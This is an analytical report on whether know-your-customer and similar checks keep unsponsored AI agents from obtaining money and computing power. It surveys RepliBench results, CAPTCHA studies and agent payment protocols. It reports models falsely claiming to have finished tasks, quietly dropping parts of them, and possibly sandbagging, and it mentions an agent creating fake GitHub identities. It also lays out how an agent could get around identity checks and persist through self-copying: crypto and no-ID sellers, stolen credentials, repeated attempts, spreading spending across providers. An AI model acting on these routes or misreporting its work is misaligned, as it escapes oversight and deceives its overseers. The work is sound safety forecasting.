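# Will identity checks keep AI agents from acquiring money and compute? Trends, forecasts and warning signs

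## What identity checks are, and how AI agents have fared against them

An identity check is how a business establishes who a customer is before it opens an account, moves money or sells something that could be misused. Banks call it a know-your-customer (KYC) check, or a know-your-business check when the customer is a company. Governments made these checks compulsory for financial firms to hinder money laundering and fraud by people. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it browse the web, run code and send messages over many steps. It can fill in an application form, but it has no legal identity, meaning that no state recognises it as a person or registered organisation that can hold accounts, sign contracts and be sued. In recent years, researchers who test whether agents could gather money and computing power on their own have therefore regarded the identity check as a step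 that would probably stop the agents.

Most AI agents in use act for a principal, a person or organisation that has given them a task and answers for what they do. When a traveller asks for a flight, for example, the agent pays with the traveller's card and needs no identity of its own. The worry is about unsponsored agents, which have no principal who has knowingly lent them an account, money or a name. An unsponsored agent might be a copy that someone stole and abandoned, or one that kept running after its developer lost control of it. It might try to open a bank account, so that it can receive and spend money, and rent a server, so that it can keep running. These tasks, and opening online accounts generally, are usually called resource acquisition. The bank, and perhaps the server company, will ask the agent to prove who it is.

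### The steps of a remote check

Banks check online applicants in roughly the same sequence, though how thoroughly they check depends on the country and the sums involved. The applicant first enters a full name, date of birth, home address and, in many countries, a tax or national identity number. The bank, or a specialist company working for it, compares these with outside records such as credit files. An AI agent can either invent details, which won't match any records, or use a real person's.

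Then the bank asks for a document. The applicant photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card, and software checks whether the layout and typefaces match a genuine document, whether the check digits in the machine-readable lines add up, and whether the image shows traces of editing. Newer passports also contain a chip, readable by phone, with data that the issuing state has signed cryptographically. Being able to edit or generate images doesn't help anyone forge that signature. Many checks still rely on the photograph alone.

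Along with submitting a document, the applicant must pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. The applicant takes a selfie or a short video, and may be asked to turn their head, while software looks for signs of a printed photograph, a replayed recording or a synthetic face. The software also compares the face with the one on the document. An agent has no face, so it must either fake one or find a human willing to show theirs. The section "Forged documents and deepfakes in remote verification" covers how often fake faces and documents get through.

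The bank also checks the name against lists of people and organisations under sanctions, office holders whose accounts need extra care, and sometimes known fraudsters. This does little against an agent using a stranger's name that is not on any list. Monitoring may do more. For as long as the account is open, the bank watches for payments that do not fit the customer it thinks it has, and it can ask for new documents or freeze the money. An agent that gets approved may therefore keep its account only briefly, and a test that ends at approval does not cover these later checks.

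### Who has to run one

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, notes that federal rules require American banks to have procedures sufficient to form a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity. A bank that follows sound procedures and still opens an account for an impostor has therefore not necessarily broken the rule. When the customer is a company, the bank looks it up in the state registry and contacts the people who manage it, so that check also ends with human beings.

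Businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money have similar duties in most large markets. The US Treasury has treated them as money transmitters since 2013, and the European Union extended its anti-money-laundering law to them in 2018. These duties fall on the company that handles the exchange. Software that only generates a cryptographic key has no customer to identify, so a program can create a bitcoin wallet on its own machine without anyone's permission.

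Anti-money-laundering law gives sellers of computing power no general duty to find out who rents their machines, because they are not financial institutions. A large cloud company commonly asks for an email address, a phone number that can receive a code, and a payment card, and it may demand documents if an order looks suspicious. Smaller sellers often ask for less, and some want only payment. Much of the identity checking behind a server rental was therefore done earlier, by the cardholder's bank. For the unsponsored agent, this makes a bank account harder to get than a server, but also more useful, since a working card would meet much of what server sellers ask for. The bank's check restricts access to computing power only where sellers insist on such a card.

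### Legal identity, humanity and login

Websites also run checks that resemble KYC but have little to do with it. The most common kind tests whether the visitor is human. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle of distorted letters, sliding pieces or traffic lights on many sign-up pages, tests only that. Solving one doesn't identify the visitor, so an agent that does so might get a free email account but is no closer to having an identity that a bank would accept.

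Logging in is a different kind of check, which shows that a visitor controls an account or a key. Computer scientists call login standards such as OAuth and WebAuthn "identity protocols" because they establish who a visitor is, but they do so only in this narrow sense, and no state is involved. *aCAPTCHA* (2026), a proposal for recognising AI agents online, separates the question these protocols settle from the one a CAPTCHA asks, and observes that a human, an automated script and a fully autonomous agent can all hold valid credentials. An agent with a customer's password can log in to that customer's bank account without passing a KYC check, because the customer passed it years before.

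Some researchers are now working on the reverse of a CAPTCHA, a test meant to identify AI agents. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes a service that asks questions about the meaning of a text, which are intended to be easy for language-model agents and hard for simpler bots. The service combines the answers with other evidence into a score that determines access to protected operations. A site could use such a score to admit agents without requiring them to pass as human, but the score would not identify who is responsible for them.

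A rising success rate on CAPTCHAs, or on account creation generally, is evidence about whether agents can acquire resources through services that require nothing more. It also shows how well agents handle images and forms, but that is only indirect evidence about whether they can open a bank account.

### What the tests have measured

Early tests avoided identity checks almost entirely. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, of four agents built from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack, and the agents solved only the easiest. They often failed to create accounts even with email providers, and for most tasks the researchers supplied the accounts so that they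 could test the later steps. For example, the agent that had to install a language model on a rented server was given a cloud account, and the one in the phishing task was given an email account and a debit card. The study therefore did not measure whether agents could pass identity checks, and its models are now several generations old.

The clearest measurement came two years later, in the spring of 2025, from a benchmark called *RepliBench*. The UK government's AI Security Institute built it to track whether agents could copy themselves across the internet without help. *RepliBench* divides this task into four capabilities: obtaining a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), obtaining resources, installing the model on new machines, and persisting there. It covers them with 20 evaluations. One, "Pass KYC Check", required the agent to produce a selfie and a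 matching photograph of a fabricated identity card that would fool a simple KYC system. Another required it to sign up for an Amazon cloud account, including simulated email and text-message verification.

All seven models tested failed the identity task completely. Many drew a card from scratch with a Python image library, and the results looked little like a government document. Others used an image generator, or a mixture of both, and did no better. The models were already strong on many of the other tasks. They could navigate compute providers' websites, rent machines of suitable size and handle cryptocurrency transactions, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. The best model passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest variants, on a generous measure that credits a model if any one of ten attempts succeeds.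 The researchers concluded that agents would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system "without human enablers". However, better image generators came out after the tests ended, and the researchers expected later models to score substantially higher on the identity task.

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* updated the series. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. According to the report, models do best at the early stages, obtaining compute and money, and struggle with the later stages of replicating and persisting. The report gives top scores of 84% for obtaining compute, 80% for obtaining weights, 70% for persisting and 46% for replicating, though different models may have set them.

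The 60% and 84% figures do not establish how often agents now pass identity checks. Passing a KYC check is listed among the competencies that RepliBench measures, but no separate rate is given for it, and it is unclear whether it is among the eleven evaluations in the average. Those eleven cover four areas, none of them labelled as money or identity. The original benchmark put the KYC task under "obtaining resources", which covered both money and compute. The corresponding category in the later results covers only compute, so no score is shown to support the remark about money.

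Even if the average includes the KYC task, failing that task would have little effect on it. If the eleven evaluations count equally, complete failure on one lowers a model's score by about nine percentage points, so a model could score 60%, or even 90%, without ever passing the identity check. In the spring results, some models excelled at renting machines but scored zero on KYC. Averages are a poor guide when a task is a required step in a longer process. Whether the identity check is a required step or one that an agent can bypass needs a separate test ("When an identity check is a bottleneck").

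The Trends Report shows that most of the work around an identity check has become much easier for agents: finding the provider, completing the sign-up, confirming an email address, and choosing and configuring a machine. By 2025, an agent that had obtained a usable identity elsewhere would have had good odds of completing simplified versions of these steps. This makes the check more important, because fewer other obstacles remain. The latest published result for the check alone is still the zero from spring 2025, which is about eighteen months old and was published with a prediction that it would not last. No 2026 result that isolates the check appears to be public, so any claim that agents pass or fail KYC checks today is an extrapolation.

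### Simulated checks and live ones

The zero also comes from a simulation. For safety, the AI Security Institute ran RepliBench in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and used imitations of outside services wherever it could. Forging identity documents for a real bank would be a crime, but using imitations limits what the tests can show. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports improvement only in "controlled, simplified environments" and cautions that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not establish that a model could replicate itself in reality.

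Nobody has published a comparison showing how much simplified test conditions distort results for identity checks, but there is a good one for CAPTCHAs. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of interactive puzzle, then made the conditions more realistic one at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles on clean pages with default settings, far more than any other model. It solved 79% when the puzzle was surrounded by irrelevant or deceptive page content. The researchers also wrote harder versions of five puzzle types, and Opus's average on those types fell from about 98% to 62%.

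Scores fell most when Song and colleagues also checked how the model had reached its answer. For eight puzzle types, they accepted a correct answer only if the record of clicks and drags was consistent with somebody actually solving the puzzle. Under this condition, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71.3% to 45.0%, which made Gemini the top scorer. The clean version of the test had therefore overstated the leading models' performance and ranked the wrong one first.

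These tests check whether a user is human, so their percentages don't carry over to KYC, although the kind of difference between them does. RepliBench asked for two matching still images, while a liveness check also judges what the applicant does in front of a camera, much as the stricter puzzles judged the path of the mouse. A real bank also checks records that the applicant cannot see, so a convincing card with an invented number will fail. It can pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer, and it changes its methods when it notices a new kind of fraud, so a trick that worked once may have stopped working by the time an agent tries it at scale. These differences suggest that success against a simulated check overstates success against a real one.

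But simulated tests can also understate what agents can do. A task built around a single imitation of a KYC system has no second bank with laxer checks, no stolen account to buy and nobody to hire. Real checks vary in quality, and an agent in the real world can choose among them, try these other routes, or attempt the same check many times under different names. If a model fails to forge an ID card in a sandbox, that shows it cannot forge that card. It shows that the model could not get a bank account only if the model has no other way to get one.

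Evidence from the open internet is thin, and none of it concerns KYC. In 2025, AI Digest had several agents choose a charity together and raise money for it on the live web. They did real fundraising and managed social media accounts, but they repeatedly failed at ordinary form fields and file sharing. By the 38th day they had written coordination documents and donation trackers that they could not share with one another. These failures have nothing to do with identity, but a test that recorded only whether an account was opened could not distinguish them from failed identity checks. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent that created several fake identities on GitHub, a platform for software developers, during a test in July 2026, though the Institute cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

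### Refusals and sandbox limits

An agent can also fail an identity task without being stopped by the check, and its score will be the same as if it had tried and produced a clumsy forgery. It may refuse to try, because developers train models not to help with crime, and forging an identity card is a clear example. In RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished tasks on which they had taken no action. Others remarked that the environment was a simulation and then refused to continue, or left out the parts that seemed ethically dubious without saying so.

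Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know what the agents could do, whether or not they were willing. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, a human overseer replaced the sentence with one announcing a plan, and the model continued from there. In the phishing run this happened ten times, for roughly 6% of the agent's actions. The method is crude, and a model pushed past its refusal may not work as well as one that never had it. But it measures capability better than counting refusals as failures, because refusals depend on the particular model and its training. The AI Security Institute found that basic techniques cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. An unsponsored agent might well be running on such a model.

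A test environment's own rules can also make identity checks look more effective than they are. *AgentBay* (2025), which describes a system that lets a person take over from an agent partway through a task, reports that agents failed 36% of CAPTCHAs and 100% of password entries. According to the paper, they failed the password entries because the system denied them access to users' passwords for security. The 100% figure therefore reflects a rule set by the designers, which would not bind an agent using a stolen password elsewhere. Similarly, in METR's study, the overseer closed one browsing session at a CAPTCHA, and the run was recorded as a failure after the agent had tried other approaches.

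A model may also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests. It found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, though in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and behaved differently. The monitor reads only what models write down, and the Institute acknowledges that it could miss reasoning they leave out.

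A failure rate for identity checks can count as evidence of a barrier only if it comes with a count of how many runs reached the check, how many made a serious attempt, how many refused, and how many the environment cut short. RepliBench's KYC result holds up better than most on this point because the AI Security Institute published examples of the identity cards that models produced, which show that at least some models clearly tried. They were bad at making pictures of identity documents, but a better image generator could remove that limitation without any change in the agent itself.

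## When an identity check is a bottleneck

An identity check is a bottleneck for a resource if AI agents rarely get past it and have no workable way to get the resource without passing it. For example, a bank could turn away every agent that applied for an account, but its check would not be a bottleneck for compute if agents could still rent all the servers they wanted by paying in some other way.

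### Routes and steps

A route is a chain of steps that ends with the agent holding the resource. On one route to a server, the agent opens a bank account, gets a card, signs up with a cloud company and sets up the machine. On another, which avoids banks, the agent obtains cryptocurrency in a self-held wallet, which anyone with the key can use and no company oversees, finds a seller who doesn't ask for a name, and sets up the machine. Every step on a route has to succeed, so the route's chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps, but the agent needs only one route to work.

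Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent passes the bank's check 2% of the time, then manages the card and the sign-up 80% of the time, and then sets up the machine 85% of the time. It would complete the whole route about 1.4% of the time (0.02 × 0.80 × 0.85). Perfecting the last two steps would raise this only to 2%, because the agent can't complete the route more often than it passes the check. Raising the pass rate on the check to 50%, with the other steps unchanged, would raise the route's success rate to 34%.

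Now suppose the agent gets cryptocurrency 10% of the time, finds a willing seller 90% of the time and sets up the machine 85% of the time. This second route involves no identity check and works 7.7% of the time, so the bank's check is not a bottleneck for getting a server. It becomes one again if the second route yields too little. If sellers who don't check identity would rent out only $200 worth of machines a month and the agent needs $5,000 worth, it has to use the bank route. "Money and compute obtained without an identity check" covers how much such sellers supply in practice.

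Agents can choose among banks, so the relevant pass rate is the one at the most lenient provider that can supply what they need. An average across providers will understate it. An agent has to pass a KYC check itself to open an account under a false name, but not to use an account that someone else opened. The AI Security Institute's description of the ability to pass a KYC check as "crucial" for rogue agents that want access to traditional financial infrastructure is therefore right only for the first kind of account.

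### Four settings for a forecast

"Are identity checks a durable barrier?" is too vague to forecast, because two people could agree on every fact and still answer it differently. The question needs to specify which resource, how much of it, for how long, and whether the agent has a principal.

Which resource an agent needs depends on how it is built. An agent that runs its own copy of a model needs the weights and a machine with expensive processors. *Personality self-replicators*, an Alignment Forum post of March 2026, describes a lighter kind of agent, built on open-source frameworks such as OpenClaw. It consists of a few text files and sends its queries to a company's hosted model. It can copy itself by copying the files, which is far easier than stealing weights, but it relies more on outside resources. For this kind of agent, the check to watch is the one on paid access to a hosted model,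 and the agent may not need a bank account.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported operating cost of roughly one dollar an hour for a system using MiniMax M2.5, a cheap Chinese model. At that rate, an agent that ran continuously would need about $730 a month. Training a new model would take vastly more money, so a source of funds that easily covers running costs may be useless for training.

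The longer an agent needs banking, the more accounts it has to open, because banks close fraudulent ones. If a bank closes a fraudulent account after 15 days on average, a year of banking takes about 24 accounts in succession.

Whether an identity check is a bottleneck can depend entirely on whom the agent is acting for. If an owner lends the agent a verified account, the check records who is responsible but doesn't limit what the agent can acquire.

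With all four settings filled in, a forecaster could ask, "By the end of 2027, will an unsponsored agent have kept at least $730 worth of computing power a month for three consecutive months?" The date and the three months are arbitrary. Someone who thinks this is unlikely might still expect an unsponsored agent to buy $20 worth of server time once, and be certain that sponsored agents will rent millions of dollars' worth.

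### Many attempts at a low pass rate

An agent can apply again after a rejection. If it passes each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a hypothetical pass rate of 2%, an agent that makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of getting at least one account, even though the check rejects 98% of attempts on average.

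Much depends on whether the attempts are independent. Banks and the companies that verify documents for them can share records of the faces, document numbers and devices used in earlier frauds, so one rejection may make the next application more likely to fail. If such records leave only 5 of the 100 attempts effectively independent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 10%. In the extreme case, the agent has only one method of forgery and everyone uses the same software to check documents. If there is a 2% chance that the method defeats the software every time and a 98% chance that it never does, the average pass rate is still 2%, but a hundred attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one attempt.

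A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator explains what varied between attempts. A hundred applications to different banks, each with a new face and document, are much closer to independent than one forgery submitted a hundred times.

A model with a true pass rate of 2% would fail ten attempts in a row about 82% of the time. RepliBench's score of zero, on a measure that allowed ten attempts, therefore doesn't by itself rule out a pass rate that would be useful to an agent with a hundred tries. However, the crude cards that the models drew suggest that the true rate was close to zero.

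### The cost of a working account

Each attempt also costs money for model usage, a phone number to receive codes, and perhaps stolen personal data. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average to get one working account, at an average cost of c/p. The agent can compare that cost with what the account yields, minus running costs, before the bank closes it.

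Suppose an attempt costs $4 and an account brings in $10 a day for 15 days, or $150 in all (again, these numbers are invented). At a pass rate of 2%, a working account costs $200, so the agent loses $50 on each. At 4%, a working account costs $100 and the agent gains $50. Doubling the pass rate makes the route profitable, even though the check still stops 96% of attempts. The last column below shows what happens if the bank closes accounts twice as fast.

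| Pass rate (invented) | Cost per working account | Gain or loss, closed after 15 days | Gain or loss, closed after 7.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400 | −$250 | −$325 |
| 2% | $200 | −$50 | −$125 |
| 4% | $100 | +$50 | −$25 |
| 8% | $50 | +$100 | +$25 |

The route breaks even when the pass rate p equals the cost of an attempt divided by the yield of an account, here about 2.7%. If better forgery raises p tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the agent still loses money, but when p is just below 2.7%, a small improvement is enough to make the route profitable. Closing accounts in half the time has the same effect on whether the route is profitable as halving the pass rate, so a bank can make up for a mediocre entry check with good monitoring.

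None of this restrains an agent that doesn't need to make a profit. If it was given money or stole some, it can buy accounts at a loss until the money runs out. The cost of an account matters most for an agent that has to earn its own money.

### Agents that pay their own way

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for such a system, which keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources without needing human involvement. They argue that one could exist in the near term and describe four levels leading up to it.

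At Level 1 the agent is a tool. A human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can stop it by revoking them. At Level 2 the agent holds its own funds, typically in a cryptocurrency wallet, and earns enough to cover its operating costs. Qu and colleagues write this break-even condition as E[R] ≥ C_op, where E[R] is expected revenue and C_op is operating cost over the same period. Operating cost includes model calls, outside tools, rented machines, transaction fees and failed attempts.

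They place the identity-gated account at Level 2. An agent at this level may be rich and still depend on one host, or on one account that someone had to prove their identity to open. The company behind that account can shut the agent down however much money it has. So in their scheme, the identity check threatens the agent mainly by tying it to an account that a company can take away. They give less attention to the difficulty of passing the check, because they expect such agents to avoid banks and pay for computing power in cryptocurrency.

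A Level 3 agent escapes by copying itself. It rents new machines and transfers its keys and memory to them, so it doesn't depend on any one machine. It lasts if new copies start faster than old ones are shut down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). A Level 4 agent can also revise its own code and tactics, test the changes and undo the bad ones, so it survives when platforms change their rules.

If every new copy of an agent needs an account behind an identity check, the pass rate still limits how fast copies can start. In the invented example above, an agent that spent each account's whole $150 yield on further attempts could afford about 37 of them. At a 2% pass rate, those attempts would produce 0.75 new accounts for every old one, and the line of copies would die out, while at 4% they would produce 1.5, and the line would grow. So for an agent that lives on its earnings, the persistence condition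 again depends on whether an account yields more than it costs.

Even a growing line can die early through bad luck. In the simplest mathematical model, where copies start and stop at constant average rates, a line that begins with one copy dies out with probability equal to the takedown rate divided by the spawn rate. With 1.5 new accounts for each one lost, that probability is two in three. Ten copies would all die out less than 2% of the time if their closures were independent. But closures may not be independent when identity records link the accounts. If a provider discovers that ten accounts share one forged face, it can close them together, so the ten copies are no safer than one.

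Many agents of this kind would have a principal anyway. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for the money that copies earn: each copy keeps its own, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy pays the developer a kind of tax on its surplus. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A developer who profits from an agent has a reason to lend it a name and a bank account, and while the developer does so, the identity check does not block the agent. The agent would lose its principal when the developer lost interest, died or lost control.

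### How much agents earn

*Self-Sovereign Agent* also contains evidence against its own forecast. It acknowledges that agents have shown little ability to support themselves over long periods. In one of its more encouraging examples, an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and, according to its builder's LinkedIn post, made about $200 in a week. An agent that costs a dollar an hour to run would cost $168 a week. The earnings and cost figures come from different systems, so they don't show that an agent made a profit, but they suggest that the margin for cheap online work is thin.

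Their main counter-evidence is a 2.5% success rate on freelance projects, reported in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built this benchmark from real commissions. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork supplied the material, and the developers kept 240 projects, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and count it as a success if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

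The 2.5% was the top score when the benchmark came out in October 2025, but by July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026). On the Scale Labs leaderboard for October 2026, Opus 5.5 scores 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra 20.83% and Fable 5.1 17.92%. The best agent now completes about one project in five, up from one in forty a year ago. Part of the rise came from better testing conditions. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents professional desktop software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their drafts. It also raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

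Those limits allow a rough version of the break-even test. The 240 projects are worth $143,991, or about $600 each on average. If the projects Fable 5 completed averaged that price, it would have earned about $95 per project attempted, against a limit of $150. Opus 4.8, which completed 8.3% of projects, would have earned about $50, the same as its limit. At the median price of $200, the two would have earned $32 and $17 per attempt. Actual spending was presumably lower than the limits, since the Center chose limits that most projects would not reach. So the published numbers don't show whether these agents were making or losing money on such work in July.

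The real position is worse than this for several reasons. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) of Epoch AI point out that tasks like these are well defined and fairly self-contained, and conclude that high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. The benchmark gives the agent a job and leaves out any work that needs direct contact with a client, whereas a freelancer has to find the client, agree on terms and get paid. Prices may also fall as agents compete for the work. In a September 2026 survey of digital freelancers, PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* found that 28.7% had faced requests to lower their rates because AI could do the job more cheaply.

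An agent could also do better than the average by picking its jobs. Early successes on the benchmark clustered in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, and an agent that took only these jobs would waste less on failures. Scores are higher on other kinds of work. The best model passes 45.9% of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks with verifiable results. But to choose well, an agent must know when its work is good enough. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on GPT-5.5's freelance projects, it accepted 17.9% of them, while human judges accepted 6.25%.

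### Is money the tighter limit?

For an unsponsored agent that has to support itself for months, low earning power has probably been a tighter limit than identity checks. Even with a verified bank account, an agent in late 2025 would have failed 39 out of 40 freelance projects. Agents' earning power is rising fast, but no comparable data series exists for identity checks.

The two limits are also connected, because the yield of an account is largely what the agent can earn through it. In the invented example, the agent broke even at a pass rate of 2.7%. If better work tripled the yield of an account to $450, it would break even at 0.9%. An agent that passed 2% of the time would then start to make money even though the check was no weaker, and evaluators who tracked only the pass rate would miss the change.

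Earning power matters much less where the agent needs a small sum once, or where the money comes from theft, gifts or a developer's starting balance. Qu and colleagues add that an agent needn't be profitable all the time or at everything. It could support itself with one narrow kind of work, and illegal work may pay better. They are right that low average earnings don't rule out such an agent, but such agents can still be rare, and a forecast of how much agents will acquire has to account for how often they succeed.

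Some income is out of reach for an agent without an identity. If a marketplace verifies freelancers before they can earn anything, an agent that earns nothing there may be able to do the work but unable to pass the check. The Remote Labor Index can't detect this because it gives every agent the work directly. RepliBench's identity task does cover the check, but it doesn't measure whether the account would have earned back its cost.

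An experiment could test whether identity or money limits an agent more by running the same agent with a verified account but no money, with money but no verified account, with both, and with neither. If the verified account made a larger difference than the money to what the agent acquired, identity would be the tighter limit. The experiment would need a benchmark that measures revenue and operating cost together, and Qu and colleagues note that the field lacks a comprehensive one. The Remote Labor Index partly meets this need with a measure called "Dollars Earned", but it credits the agent with what the human professional charged, and no client pays the agent.

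## Agent payment protocols and accounts opened by agents

If an owner gave an agent a card number and some passwords, the agent could buy anything from anyone, and merchants would have trouble telling its orders from fraud. Since 2025, Google, OpenAI, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard have published protocols that give agents narrower authority to spend, such as a signed permission or a payment token with a limit. In April 2026, Stripe and the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced a scheme that lets an agent open accounts as well as pay.

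These designs could weaken the identity barrier, because a single verified login opens many services without new checks. They could also preserve it, since every chain of permissions must start from a verified principal. The outcome depends largely on how strictly that principal is verified, and the verification is often weaker than a KYC check.

### Paying through an agent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the user approved the goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the card network and payment companies that the user approved the charge.

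If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it. The agent then passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the user the purchase and collects a signature. No language model may operate this screen, because the agent could be the attacker. Next, the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment, verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential. The merchant then checks the Checkout Mandate against the basket it signed and completes the sale.

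If the user is away, the agent works from "open" mandates that the user signed earlier, which limit what it may buy. PayPal, describing an earlier version of AP2, gives budget, product categories and timing as examples of these limits. An open mandate contains the agent's public key, so another agent can't use it. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for it with its own key and submits both mandates. The merchant and the credential provider then use ordinary code to check whether the purchase falls within the limits.

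No step in this sequence establishes the user's legal identity. The credential provider must verify that the agent may use a given card or account, but the bank that issued it checked the customer's identity earlier, outside the protocol. Merchants can verify a signature against a credential that belongs to the user or against a list of agent providers they trust. A merchant that uses a list trusts the company behind the agent to have obtained the user's approval. AP2 also allows one company to play every role in the transaction, in which case no independent party verifies the transaction.

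Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. The number of partners is weak evidence of how much AP2 is used. AP2 provides proof of the user's approval, but the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which hosts a working group on agent commerce, points out that this proof does not give the agent a means of payment. Each card network supplies its own limited credential for making payments, and no open standard covers them all.

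The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) provides a way to pay. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* credits it to Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer saves a card in ChatGPT. At checkout, OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment processor with an allowance that specifies one merchant, one checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The processor returns a single-use token restricted to those limits, and OpenAI forwards it to the merchant.

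OpenAI must also send risk signals, such as a score for "card testing" (trying out stolen card numbers). The cardholder's name and billing address are optional. Cards are the only accepted payment method, so an ACP purchase relies on whatever identity check the card issuer did. According to the protocol's website, any agent can send a purchase request to a checkout that supports ACP, and the merchant decides which agents or transactions to accept.

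ACP has had a poor start as a payment system. OpenAI opened Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature built on ACP, in September 2025 and closed it in March 2026. According to Eco, about a dozen Shopify merchants went live on it. ChatGPT users now choose products in the chat and pay on the merchant's site, and OpenAI uses ACP mainly for finding products.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses a different problem. Merchants' bot defences also block legitimate shopping agents. Under the protocol, Visa approves an agent, which then signs its web requests with a private key. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the merchant reconstructs the signed text from the request and verifies the signature with the agent's public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from a Visa-approved agent and was not altered on the way. The merchant also learns whether the agent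 is browsing or trying to pay, and can use further signatures to help recognise the customer.

The protocol came from work with payment companies that Cloudflare (2025) announced in October, and it builds on Web Bot Auth, a general standard for signing web requests. Visa publishes sample code for merchants, and in April 2026 it launched a gateway that accepts this protocol, ACP and others. Visa's approval covers the agent's software but doesn't verify the identity of the person using it.

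Mastercard Agent Pay lets an approved agent pay with a limited credential. Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* describes a security review that each agent must pass before it joins a list of trusted agents. The company that runs the agent has the consumer log in and authorise payment, then obtains a token that stands in for the card. The agent submits the token at checkout, and the merchant's processor converts it into an ordinary card payment. The bank that issued the card can see that an approved agent started the transaction.

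In March 2026 Mastercard and Google published Verifiable Intent, a companion specification that links the user's verified identity, the instructions given to the agent and the outcome. Each party sees only the part it needs. Mastercard reports live agent transactions in Thailand and Latin America but gives no volumes, and it says the exchange of intent data between agents and merchants is still to come.

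Merchants therefore learn more about the agent than about the person behind it. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a paper on this problem that Cloudflare published in November 2026. When an agent runs on a remote server, the website no longer gets direct information about the user, yet it often bears the loss from a disputed order or an abused password. Cloudflare now offers a Hashed User ID, which distinguishes users without naming them, so a site can act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking everyone else who uses it. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take agent identity to a standards body, but it hasn't named the members.

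### How an agent opens a Cloudflare account

Cloudflare (2026) introduced its scheme with Stripe on 30 April 2026. To have an agent build a website and put it online at a new address, a developer first logs in to Stripe and starts a project with Stripe's command-line tool. The agent then requests a machine-readable catalogue of services and chooses Cloudflare's domain registration from it.

Stripe then attests to the developer's identity. If the developer's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare asks the developer to grant the agent access to it. Otherwise Cloudflare immediately creates an account, without anyone visiting a sign-up page, and returns an API token, a key that lets the agent give Cloudflare instructions.

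For anything that costs money, Stripe adds a payment token that Cloudflare can charge, so the agent never handles the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. The agent buys the domain, uploads the site and puts it online.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that still need a person: logging in to Stripe, accepting terms of service, setting up billing, and deciding which code to merge. But Stripe's documentation describes an option that accepts a provider's terms without prompting anyone, and once the developer has logged in and added a card, the agent can continue alone.

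Stripe's catalogue now lists more than 60 providers. Besides web hosting, they sell email addresses, phone services, access to language models, and sandboxes where programs can run. E2B, one of the sandbox companies, lets a program run for up to 24 hours at a time. Yip writes in *E2B sandboxes are now available through Stripe Projects* that Stripe can vouch for a customer to any provider in the network, because it already knows who the customer is and has a payment method.

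The default spending limit of $100 a month applies to each provider separately, so an agent using three providers can spend $300 a month, and one using 60 could spend $6,000. The default limits at eight providers would cover the $730 a month that an agent needs at a dollar an hour, if all eight sold something it could use. *Cloudflare lässt die KI-Agenten los*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, calls the limit a safety net made of paper, because an owner who runs several agents or forgets to adjust the limits could quickly lose control of the costs.

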